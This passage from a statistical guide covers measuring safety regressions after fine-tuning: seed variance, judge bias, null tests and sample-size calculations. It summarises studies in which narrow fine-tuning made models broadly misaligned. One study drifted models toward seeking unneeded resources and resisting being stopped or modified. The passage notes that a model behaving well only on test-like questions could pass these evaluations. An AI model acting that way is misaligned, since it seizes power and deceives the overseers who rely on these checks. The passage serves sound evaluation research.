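Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. They used five seeds per setting, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and scored harmfulness as the share of 440 harmful requests that each model carried out. The scores varied most between seeds for Llama after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

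Some of that range is answer noise, because the models answered at temperature 0.7. A 9-point range among five models suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Answer noise on 440 requests can contribute at most 2 points, so most of the spread probably came from the seeds. The 9-point range is also the largest among many settings, and a typical setting would vary less.

The main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every setting, held despite the noise. Smaller effects were less certain. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have found the opposite. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated tests of one model generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. A team that measures answer noise only on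 the baseline may therefore underestimate it for the fine-tuned model.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new datasets to improve accuracy. They then retrained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. This variation invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

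They put the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and describe training variation as roughly twice as large. They seem to be comparing the full range of scores across runs with only half the width of the sampling interval. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the seed standard deviation is about two and a half times that. Three runs are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. The 95% interval for the seed standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure than normally distributed variation.

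Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either. The one accuracy effect they still defend, a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of recipe, is based on 15 separately trained models.

Some other metrics varied little across the three runs. All three reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%, with the 41% in the run that scored worst. A behavioural metric can therefore vary much less than accuracy between runs or just as much, so the team has to measure the variation in each metric it uses.

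Variation between seeds also differs across safety metrics. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three fine-tuning recipes on Qwen3-8B, at up to twelve stages of training. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests on XSTest. A single seed standard deviation for the whole battery would be too large for unsafe answers or too small for refusals.

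*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports attack success rates for models that learn several tasks in turn, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. The worked example uses 1.5 points, the middle of that range.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which isolates the contribution of safety training. Chang and colleagues took three models pretrained on each of 25 datasets and gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Estimating a dataset's average from a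 single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, and using three models from separate pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

A regression check on a fine-tune holds the pretrained model fixed, so only the last 19% applies, which is a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. All these models had a billion parameters, and a larger model or a lighter fine-tune may vary less.

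Some improvements can be detected despite seed variation, even in a tiny model. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness, covering nearly the whole range of the last fourteen checkpoints across all recipes. On a test of whether the model resists a wrong number stated by the user, however, the same three seeds passed between 21 and 29 of 36 items, while the earlier released model passed 16. An improvement in all three runs is much better evidence for the recipe than the best run's score alone.

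### One seed significant, the other not

A study with two seeds can test each run separately and count how many show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* for emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, fine-tuned copies on secure code for comparison, and had another model score the answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10. Two models were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code on both seeds. Three others were significantly more misaligned on only one seed, and they class these as inconsistent.

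This pattern could appear even if the seed had no effect. Suppose the misalignment is real and identical in every run, and each test has 60% power. Both runs would be significant 36% of the time, and exactly one would be significant 48% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the inconsistent models, worsened by 0.99 on one seed, which was not significant, and by 2.06 on the other, which was. Qwen3-235B, which worsened by 1.02 and 1.21, counts as consistent. Counting significant runs makes these models look more different than they are. Averaging the runs and putting an interval around the average uses the same data better, although with two runs the interval will be very wide unless the seed variance is estimated from other data.

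### The same score from different answers

Models fine-tuned with different seeds can also get the same score while giving different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks, and compared the test predictions of every pair of models for each task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across seeds, but two models still gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

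Models trained with different seeds agreed 98% of the time on a sentiment task but only 68% of the time on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The COPA models averaged 73% accuracy. Two models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree about 61% of the time, so the seed strongly affected which questions each model got wrong.

This matters when a team reads the flips to find out what the fine-tuning did. Apart from answer noise, the 30 newly answered requests in the refusal example are real changes in this checkpoint, but a retrained model might comply with a different set. A pattern that appears across two or three seeds is a much better guide to what is wrong with the training data than a pattern from one seed.

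### Late checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Retraining a large model several times is often too expensive. One alternative is to measure how much scores vary across several checkpoints saved near the end of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) checked how well this works by pretraining 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They compared the spread of these models' scores on each benchmark with the standard deviation of scores across the last checkpoints of a run, divided by the average score.

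Benchmarks that varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs. The R², which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.82 for different initial weights and 0.86 for different data orders. Estimating variation between runs from late checkpoints requires extra evaluation but no extra training. Averaging the scores of late checkpoints also helps to compare training recipes. In one test, Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the combined score for 30 tasks.

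A high correlation between checkpoint noise and run-to-run noise shows which benchmarks are noisy, but the two may still differ in size. A team can't use the checkpoint standard deviation as σ in the formula until it has retrained a few models and worked out how the two compare for its own recipes. The evidence also comes from pretraining and may not carry over to fine-tuning.

Late checkpoints also share their initial weights and nearly all of their training history. If a run goes wrong early, as one of the three Greek runs may have done, its last checkpoints could all have similarly bad scores. Fine-tuning usually ends with very small updates, which makes the last few checkpoints even more alike. Using earlier checkpoints can instead overestimate the variation between runs, because behaviour may still be changing. In *Safety for Whom?*, further training tended to reduce needless refusals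 and increase harmful compliance, so the spread between checkpoints would include that trend.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints from one run is better at revealing noise than at ruling it out. If the refusal rate swings by 3 points between them, a 3-point fall at the final checkpoint is weak evidence that the training recipe lowers refusal. Even if the rate is steady across those checkpoints, another seed could give a quite different result.

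## Judges, prompts and servers: measuring the noise floor

Most behavioural metrics have no answer key. To decide whether a reply refuses a harmful request, flatters the user or accepts correction, evaluators usually ask another AI model, the judge. A strict judge and a lenient one can give the same model quite different scores. Scores can also depend on the format of the prompt or the servers that run the model. These errors distort a regression check only if they affect the baseline and the fine-tuned model differently, which they sometimes do.

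### Random error and bias in the judge

A judge makes random errors when it gives the same reply different scores on different occasions. Averaging over many replies reduces these errors, as it does answer noise. A judge is biased if it is consistently too harsh or too lenient, and averaging over more replies does not remove this bias.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, measured both the judge's random error and the variation in the model's replies. Claude Sonnet 5 rated a small Qwen model's replies from 1 to 7 and rated a fifth of them twice. The judge's random error had a standard deviation of 0.26 points and contributed only 8% of the variance in a paired comparison. Nearly all the rest came from the Qwen model, whose replies to the same prompt varied in quality.

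Bias was a bigger problem. Claude Opus 5 ranked the replies in much the same order as Sonnet 5 but rated them 0.36 points lower on average. If evaluators had scored the baseline with Sonnet and the new model with Opus, they would have measured a decline even if the model's behaviour had not changed, and that decline would have been larger than 0.3 points, the smallest change that Kaplan considered important. The same could happen if a provider updates the judge between the two evaluations. Evaluators should therefore keep the baseline's replies and score them again with the current judge.

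The choice of judge greatly affects a single model's score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* divides the variance of a score among the questions, the judge, the wording of the prompt, the temperature and their interactions. Messing calls the result total evaluation error. In the paper's safety application, three judges labelled the same replies as safe or unsafe. They largely agreed on the overall share of safe replies but disagreed about which ones were safe. These disagreements accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt accounted for about 4%.

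The usual standard error comes from one judge and one prompt, so it leaves out the variation between judges and between prompts. Messing found it 43% too small in the safety application, so the correct standard error was about 1.75 times as large. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time in the safety application, and only 49% of the time in an application where judges rated ideology on a scale from 1 to 5.

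Adding questions makes these intervals less reliable if some judges are stricter overall than others. With one judge and N questions,

variance of the score = judge variance + (question and answer variance) / N

The usual interval includes only the second term. Suppose the judges' biases have a standard deviation of 1 point and a model passes 90% of the time. The usual 95% interval then contains the model's average score across all judges 94% of the time with 50 questions, 88% with 500 and only 56% with 5,000. As N grows, the interval narrows around the score that this one judge would give. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000.

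### What cancels when both models share a judge

A regression check uses only the difference between two scores, which stays the same if the judge adds 5 points to both. A judge's quirks about particular replies also partly cancel if the two models answer the same question similarly. Messing's figures therefore probably overstate the error in a before-and-after comparison.

With pass-or-fail labels, the cancellation is not quite complete. Let p be the true pass rate, s the share of true passes that the judge labels as passes, and f the share of true failures that it also labels as passes. Then

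measured pass rate = f + (s − f)p

If s and f are the same for both models, subtracting one rate from the other gives

measured decline = (s − f) × true decline

The constant f is gone, but the judge's mistakes still shrink the measured decline. In a later study, Kaplan used a judge that recognised all the correct medical advice in a test sample but only 77% of the harmful advice. On average, it would measure a 3-point rise in harmful advice as 2.3 points. Such a judge makes real regressions harder to detect, but it doesn't create false ones.

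This calculation fails if fine-tuning changes how the model writes, because s and f may then differ between the two models. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies in other styles without changing their meaning. When the replies read like stories, the share of harmful replies missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points for three of the four safety judges.

An error of that size could hide the regression in the refusal example. Suppose the true rate of harmful compliance rose from 10% to 13%, and the judge caught every harmful reply from the baseline but missed 24% of those from a new model that had started writing its replies as stories. The measured rate for the new model would be 9.9%, and the evaluators would see no regression. The fourth judge, Llama Guard, erred in the other direction. The share of safe replies that it wrongly flagged rose by 6 percentage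 points, which would look like a regression in a model that had only changed its style.

Asking the judge again would not help much, since Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that errors caused by a reply's style mostly persisted when a safety judge scored it again. Human labels can correct them. In prediction-powered inference, people score a random sample of each model's replies, and the evaluators use that sample to estimate the judge's bias:

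corrected score = average judge score on all replies + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled replies

The full method also gives the judge's scores less weight if they track the human scores poorly.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) demonstrates the method on synthetic data. The new version of a writing assistant is truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but it writes shorter text, and the judge gives longer text higher scores. The judge's scores on 60 items show a decline of 0.08 points. With human labels for 15 items from each version, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

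The judge in this example agreed closely with the human scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected tests produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. When agreement is high, there is little random error, so even a small bias can become statistically significant. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model, and the correction depends on choosing the replies to label at random.

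It is still unclear how much judge error usually remains in a comparison between a baseline and its fine-tune. Messing acknowledges that the breakdown leaves out interactions between the judge and the model under test, which are the part of the error that wouldn't cancel. The closest figure comes from a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 17 models ran under six harnesses, the software that lets a model act on a computer. A harness's average effect cancels when two models share it, but some models suit a particular harness better than others. This interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points per model, which adds about 5 points of error to the gap between two models. The leaderboard's own intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while the reanalysis's wider intervals separated none. A baseline and its fine-tune are much more alike than two unrelated models,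 so their interaction is probably smaller.

### Prompt format and servers

Prompt wording can matter a lot if it affects whether evaluators can read the answer. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies reached the length limit before giving one. Counting these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%. Using the same prompt for both models doesn't remove the problem if fine-tuning has made the model wordier, because more of the new model's replies will reach the limit before giving an answer, and it will seem to know less. Evaluators should count replies without a readable answer separately for each model.

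Servers affect scores partly through rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests they process together. If two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the standard deviation of accuracy was mostly about 1 to 2 points, but it reached 9 points for a reasoning model on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

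The 9 points are within the range of ordinary answer noise, which can reach √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, on AIME'24's 30 problems. Rounding differences therefore acted much like a fresh sample of answers. Kübler and colleagues likewise saw flips between runs that were identical in theory. This kind of error shrinks with more questions, and the paired standard error already includes it.

A server setting that pushes many answers in the same direction is more dangerous. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one Claude model scored 6 points higher on the same Terminal-Bench tasks with no limits on computing resources than with the strictest limits. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the configurations match. Memory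 limits shouldn't affect chat-only tests, but they could affect safety tests in which the model runs programs. Running both models with the same configuration removes most of the problem.

### The null test

Evaluators can measure the random part of these errors by comparing a model with itself:

1. Run the unchanged model through the whole pipeline twice, with the same questions but new answers and new judge scores. If the real comparison will use two servers, the null test should too.
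2. For each metric, subtract one score from the other and calculate a 95% interval exactly as in the real comparison.
3. Take the spread of the differences as the noise floor. A single pair of runs gives only one difference per metric, so divide each difference by its standard error. Across the battery, these ratios should have a standard deviation of about 1.
4. Count the intervals that exclude zero. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of them should.

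With 40 independent metrics, five or more intervals will exclude zero only about 5% of the time. A count that high suggests that the intervals are too narrow or that something changed between the runs, such as the judge's version.

The noise floor is a lower limit on the error in a real comparison. The null test runs the same model twice on the same questions, so it misses seed variation and the question noise that arises when fine-tuning affects some questions more than others. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often vary more from run to run, so evaluators should run the null test on both the new model and the baseline.

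A null test also can't show that a judge is unbiased. As Kaplan explains, both samples come from the same model, so even a very biased judge will find no difference between them on average. The test shows only that judge bias cancels between two sets of replies in the same style. Fine-tuning may change the style, so the test is not direct evidence that bias cancels in before-and-after comparisons, although Kaplan's later paper treats it as such. Human labels on replies from both models are a better check.

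Kaplan added a second null test for faults in the serving software. It used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or replaces each piece. With the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same probabilities as the full model's own output, apart from rounding. If the ordinary null test finds no difference and this one does, the fault is in the software. Kaplan found two such defects with the test during development, and also measured a small, unexplained decline of 0.14 rating points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.27) on a Llama model. A team that fine-tunes with LoRA could do something similar by serving the baseline with an untrained adapter, which normally has no effect on the output.

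### Testing the method on deliberate regressions

A team also needs to know whether its evaluation detects real changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately created regressions by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from 0% to 100%. The main comparisons used the model trained only on correct advice as the baseline, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself.

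Two of the metrics were self-interest, which measures whether the model declines resources or powers it doesn't need, and oversight, which measures whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each had 30 basic questions, or stems, with six paraphrases of each, for 180 prompts. The third metric was refusal, measured on 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Another Llama model classified the replies.

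Every model answered every prompt twice, which gave 40 null tests for each metric. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero. For oversight, 1 interval excluded zero, and for harmful requests, none did. Correct intervals should produce counts like these, but 40 tests are a fairly weak check, because intervals with a 10% false-alarm rate would still give two or fewer exclusions about 22% of the time.

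To calculate the intervals, Kaplan resampled whole stems, not single paraphrases. A team that resampled single paraphrases could still pass the null test, because when nothing has changed, the differences on a stem's six paraphrases are unrelated chance errors. In a real regression, the paraphrases of a stem tend to shift together. This correlation hardly changed the variance where the model had barely drifted, but tripled it where the drift was largest.

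When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Its random error accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the tested models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than improving the classifier would. Messing found that judges contribute a large share of the variance, which is consistent with these results because Messing compared different judges. Kaplan used the same judge throughout, so disagreement between judges could not add to the variance.

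Kaplan also retrained a few models with a second seed. At the 100% dose, self-interest scores fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points for Qwen, and by 30.6 and 25.3 points for Llama. The results agreed within their intervals.

The original Qwen model's self-interest score differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. In one comparison the gap was 2.8 points, but it fell to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, often because the model had misread the question. Much of that gap may have come from how the classifier handled those replies. Null tests on a single server can't reveal differences between servers, so Kaplan recommends running all the models on the same one.

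The table shows the minimum detectable effect, in percentage points, for six comparisons with little or no measured drift in self-interest:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning: 75% harmful data vs correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen with reasoning: harmful vs correct examples in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen without reasoning: correct advice vs original model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
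| Qwen without reasoning: 25% harmful data vs correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: correct medical advice vs original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: prudent financial advice vs correct medical advice | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

The self-interest test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and so its answers had little room to vary. Kaplan estimates that the test would need 50 to 140 stems to detect a 5-point change in Llama, or in Qwen with reasoning off.

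The harmful-request test was much too small to detect modest regressions. After training on correct medical advice, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests with reasoning on fell from 87% to 79%, a drop the test could not distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the same training reduced refusals by 31 percentage points.

### A regression that appeared only with reasoning off

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and users can switch this off. Kaplan ran the same fine-tuned models both ways. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice:

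| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful data seemed almost unchanged with reasoning on (95% interval from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.4), but a 30-point fall appeared with reasoning off. Testing with reasoning on was much worse at revealing the effect of the training, even though that setting had the smaller minimum detectable effect. Asking ten times as many questions with reasoning on would have narrowed the interval around a similarly small change without revealing the 30-point fall.

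Measurements of the model's internal activity also support the view that the weights had changed. Activity along a direction associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at the 100% dose. In another experiment, about 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning reduced the fall at the 75% dose from 21 points to 5. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning both on and off, because operators often shorten or disable it to save time and money.

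These results come from two small models and three behaviours, all tested in chat, with only one training run for most doses. Two AI judges also rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from an evaluation, so a model that behaves well only on questions that look like tests could pass.

The study also provides less evidence about small regressions than about large ones. Kaplan knew how much harmful data each model was trained on, but not how much its behaviour had truly changed. He calculated the minimum detectable effects from the standard errors after the experiments. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, self-interest fell by a measured 4.7 points, which the test could not distinguish from zero. The same model gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, compared with none for the model trained on correct advice, so the fall may well have been a real regression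 that 30 stems were too few to confirm.

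## How small a change one metric can detect

Kaplan calculated minimum detectable effects after the experiments, but a team can do so before writing any questions. It has to decide how small a decline it wants to catch and estimate how noisy the comparison will be.

### Where the factor of 2.8 comes from

Let δ be the true decline on a metric and SE the standard error of the measured decline. If the team could repeat the test many times, its measurements would form a bell curve centred on δ with a standard deviation of SE. A two-sided test at the 5% level flags the metric when the measured change is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If δ equals 1.96 standard errors, the centre of the curve sits exactly on that threshold and the test has 50% power. For 80% power, the centre has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Therefore

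minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

Other choices change only the multiplier:

| Power | Two-sided test, 5% level | One-sided test, 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.80 | 2.49 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 2.93 |
| 95% | 3.60 | 3.29 |

The number of questions needed grows with the square of the multiplier. At 80% power, testing only for declines needs about 21% fewer questions than a two-sided test. Raising the power of a two-sided test from 80% to 95% needs 66% more. The 80% standard is a convention, which Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe as the usual requirement in public health research. They say that psychology experiments typically fall short of it. At 80% power, a test has a one-in-five chance of missing a regression of the stated size, which looks rather high for a serious safety metric.

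### From standard errors to questions

For pass-or-fail scores, the paired standard error is √(f/N), where f is the flip rate and N the number of questions. Putting this into the formula and solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × f / δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. The last column shows the number of questions per model for an unpaired test of two models that pass half the time.

| True decline | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Unpaired |
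|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 628 | 942 | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 436 | 872 | 1,740 | 2,620 | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 981 | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,890 | 9,810 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 | 23,500 | 39,200 |

Halving the decline quadruples the number of questions. Many behavioural test sets have a few hundred questions, so they can detect declines of about 5 points at best. (These figures are for a single metric. A team that tests dozens at once needs more questions for each, because it has to set a stricter threshold.)

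In the refusal example, 45 of 500 requests flipped. Using this count instead of the totals alone lowers the minimum detectable effect from nearly 6 points to 3.8 and raises the power to detect a 3-point fall from 32% to about 61%. Reaching 80% power would take about 785 requests.

The flip rate depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model. In Kotawala's data on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, two closely related models got different scores on 0.4% of the questions, and two unrelated ones on 26%. A baseline and a heavily fine-tuned version could have a flip rate anywhere between those two. A team that wants to detect a 2-point decline and assumes a 10% flip rate will write 1,960 questions. If the flip rate turns out to be 30%, the smallest decline the team can reliably detect with those questions is 3.5 points.

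Two effects measured on the same number of questions may therefore need quite different amounts of evidence. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares changes to systems that answer questions about videos. Adding evidence to the prompt flipped only 2.5% to 7.5% of the answers, while changing which video frames the model saw flipped more. A 3.0-point gain from the added evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from changing the frames.

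A team has to estimate the flip rate before the fine-tuned model exists. The flip rate in a null test gives a lower limit, but earlier fine-tunes or a pilot on a few hundred questions are better guides. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* tested the pilot approach with 144 systems that answered reading questions. How often two systems agreed on the development questions had a correlation of 0.99 with how often they agreed on the test questions.

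If the evaluators average several answers per question, they should replace f with the variance of the per-question differences. If the questions come in groups, they should multiply N by the design effect.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs per bias to search for biases that affect a model's decisions but that the model doesn't mention. It detected 52 biases, between 1.5 and 6.0 points in size, and found the smallest with the larger samples or less stringent thresholds. Only 35 of the 52 had confidence intervals that excluded zero, probably because the study detected the biases with McNemar's paired test but calculated the intervals with a method for unpaired samples.

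### Checking whether a test is large enough

Kotawala uses the same formula to judge public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the paper calculates N*, the number of questions that would give 80% power if the true gap equalled the observed one. The resolution ratio is then

q = N / N*

and Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if q is below 1. Among 40 comparisons of five open models on four tests, 11 were unresolved. They included all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, but none of the larger ones.

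One of the 11 compared a baseline with its own fine-tune. Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version got different scores on 144 of 1,172 science questions, and the Instruct version scored 1.5 points higher overall. Detecting a gap that small would take 4,081 questions, about 3.5 times as many as the test has.

Larger tests don't necessarily solve the problem. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved, and allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised this to six. Detecting one gap of 6.6 points seemed to require about 430 questions, but the estimate rose to 13,600 after allowing for grouping, because much of the gap came from particular subjects. A regression concentrated in one kind of harmful request would likewise increase the number of questions needed in a refusal test.

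The formula works well on real data. For each of three pairs of models, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size from their results, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. In simulations, the exact version of the test had a median power of 76%, slightly below the 80% expected from the formula.

For a single comparison, the resolution ratio adds nothing to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. It is the observed gap, measured in standard errors, divided by 2.80 and squared. A gap with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a ratio of 0.49, so an "unresolved" gap can still be significant. The fall in refusal was both, with a ratio of 0.64. A team would do better to calculate N* from the smallest decline it cares about, before it sees any results. The ratio then shows whether the test is large enough, which the p-value can't do.

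Kotawala also describes an easy mistake that halves the calculated sample size. Many power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, and the mistake is to multiply their answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is here the correlation between the two models' scores. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, G*Power and R's pwr package both give 736 questions per model, which this shortcut reduces to 515. The correct number is 1,028, because the variance of a difference includes the noise of both models, roughly 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), and the shortcut includes only one model's noise.

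A team that made this mistake would believe it had 80% power but would have about 51%. Kotawala shows how easily the tools lead to the error but doesn't claim that published evaluations contain it. Working from the flip rate avoids the problem, because flips already include both models' noise.

### Power by simulation

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined statistical power on GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tests. The smallest test had 147 examples and a minimum detectable effect of 5.3 points, but papers claiming a new record on it reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. For a test with 1,725 examples, the minimum detectable effect was 1.6 points and the average reported improvement was 0.6. The paper estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements it surveyed had adequate power.

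It also recommends a method that works when no formula fits:

1. Assume a true decline and a flip rate.
2. Generate artificial results for a test of the planned size.
3. Run the planned significance test on them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the test finds the decline is its power.

Simulation is particularly useful when the questions come from a few dozen templates or when a judge scores replies on a scale. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, a free Python library that simulates evaluations and estimates their minimum detectable effects.

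### Finding out where the decline is

A team that finds a decline in refusal will probably want to know whether it is worse in some languages or topics than in others, which takes far more data than detecting the overall decline. If half the requests are in English and half in Greek, the estimated decline in each language has a standard error √2 times that of the overall estimate, and the difference between the languages has a standard error twice that of the overall estimate. If that difference is half the size of the overall decline, the team needs 4 × 4 = 16 times as many requests to detect it, as Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

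Suppose the refusal rate fell by 2.25 points in English and 3.75 in Greek. Detecting the overall fall of 3 points takes about 785 requests, while detecting the difference between the languages takes about 12,600. A test just large enough to detect a regression therefore provides very little information about where it is. Differences between languages may be larger, and a regression confined to Greek would be much easier to locate.

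### Behaviours that almost never happen

Now suppose a model complies with 0.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 0.9% afterwards. The change is only half a percentage point, but it more than doubles the number of harmful answers. If each model answers its own independent set of N requests, the variance of the difference is

(0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / N = 0.0129 / N

and 80% power requires

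N = 7.85 × 0.0129 / 0.005² ≈ 4,050

answers from each model. The team can then expect about 16 harmful answers from the baseline and 36 from the new model. With 500 answers each it would expect two and four or five, and the chance of detecting the change would be only about 7%.

As a rule of thumb, detecting a doubling of a small rate p takes about 24/p independent answers from each model. That is 24,000 answers if the baseline fails once in 1,000 answers, and 240,000 if it fails once in 10,000.

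Using the same requests for both models helps only if they tend to fail on the same ones. If the new model fails on every request that the baseline failed on, plus some new ones, the results differ on just 0.5% of requests, and about 1,570 requests are enough to detect the change. Pairing helps very little if the two models' failures are unrelated.

When there are only a few failures, the bell curve is a poor approximation and the team should use an exact test. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, compared ordinary prompting with instructions tailored to that state. Human raters found six safety failures in 72 replies with the tailored instructions and one in 72 without. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, this difference is 1.96 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.0496, which would be just significant.

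Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.116 that seven failures would split at least this unevenly if chance alone divided them between two groups of 72 replies, so *PresenceBench* treats the result as a hypothesis to test rather than a loss of safety. For paired results, the equivalent is the exact McNemar test. Exact tests are a little conservative, so the example with 0.4% and 0.9% would need closer to 4,400 answers per model than 4,050.

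### When there are no failures at all

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

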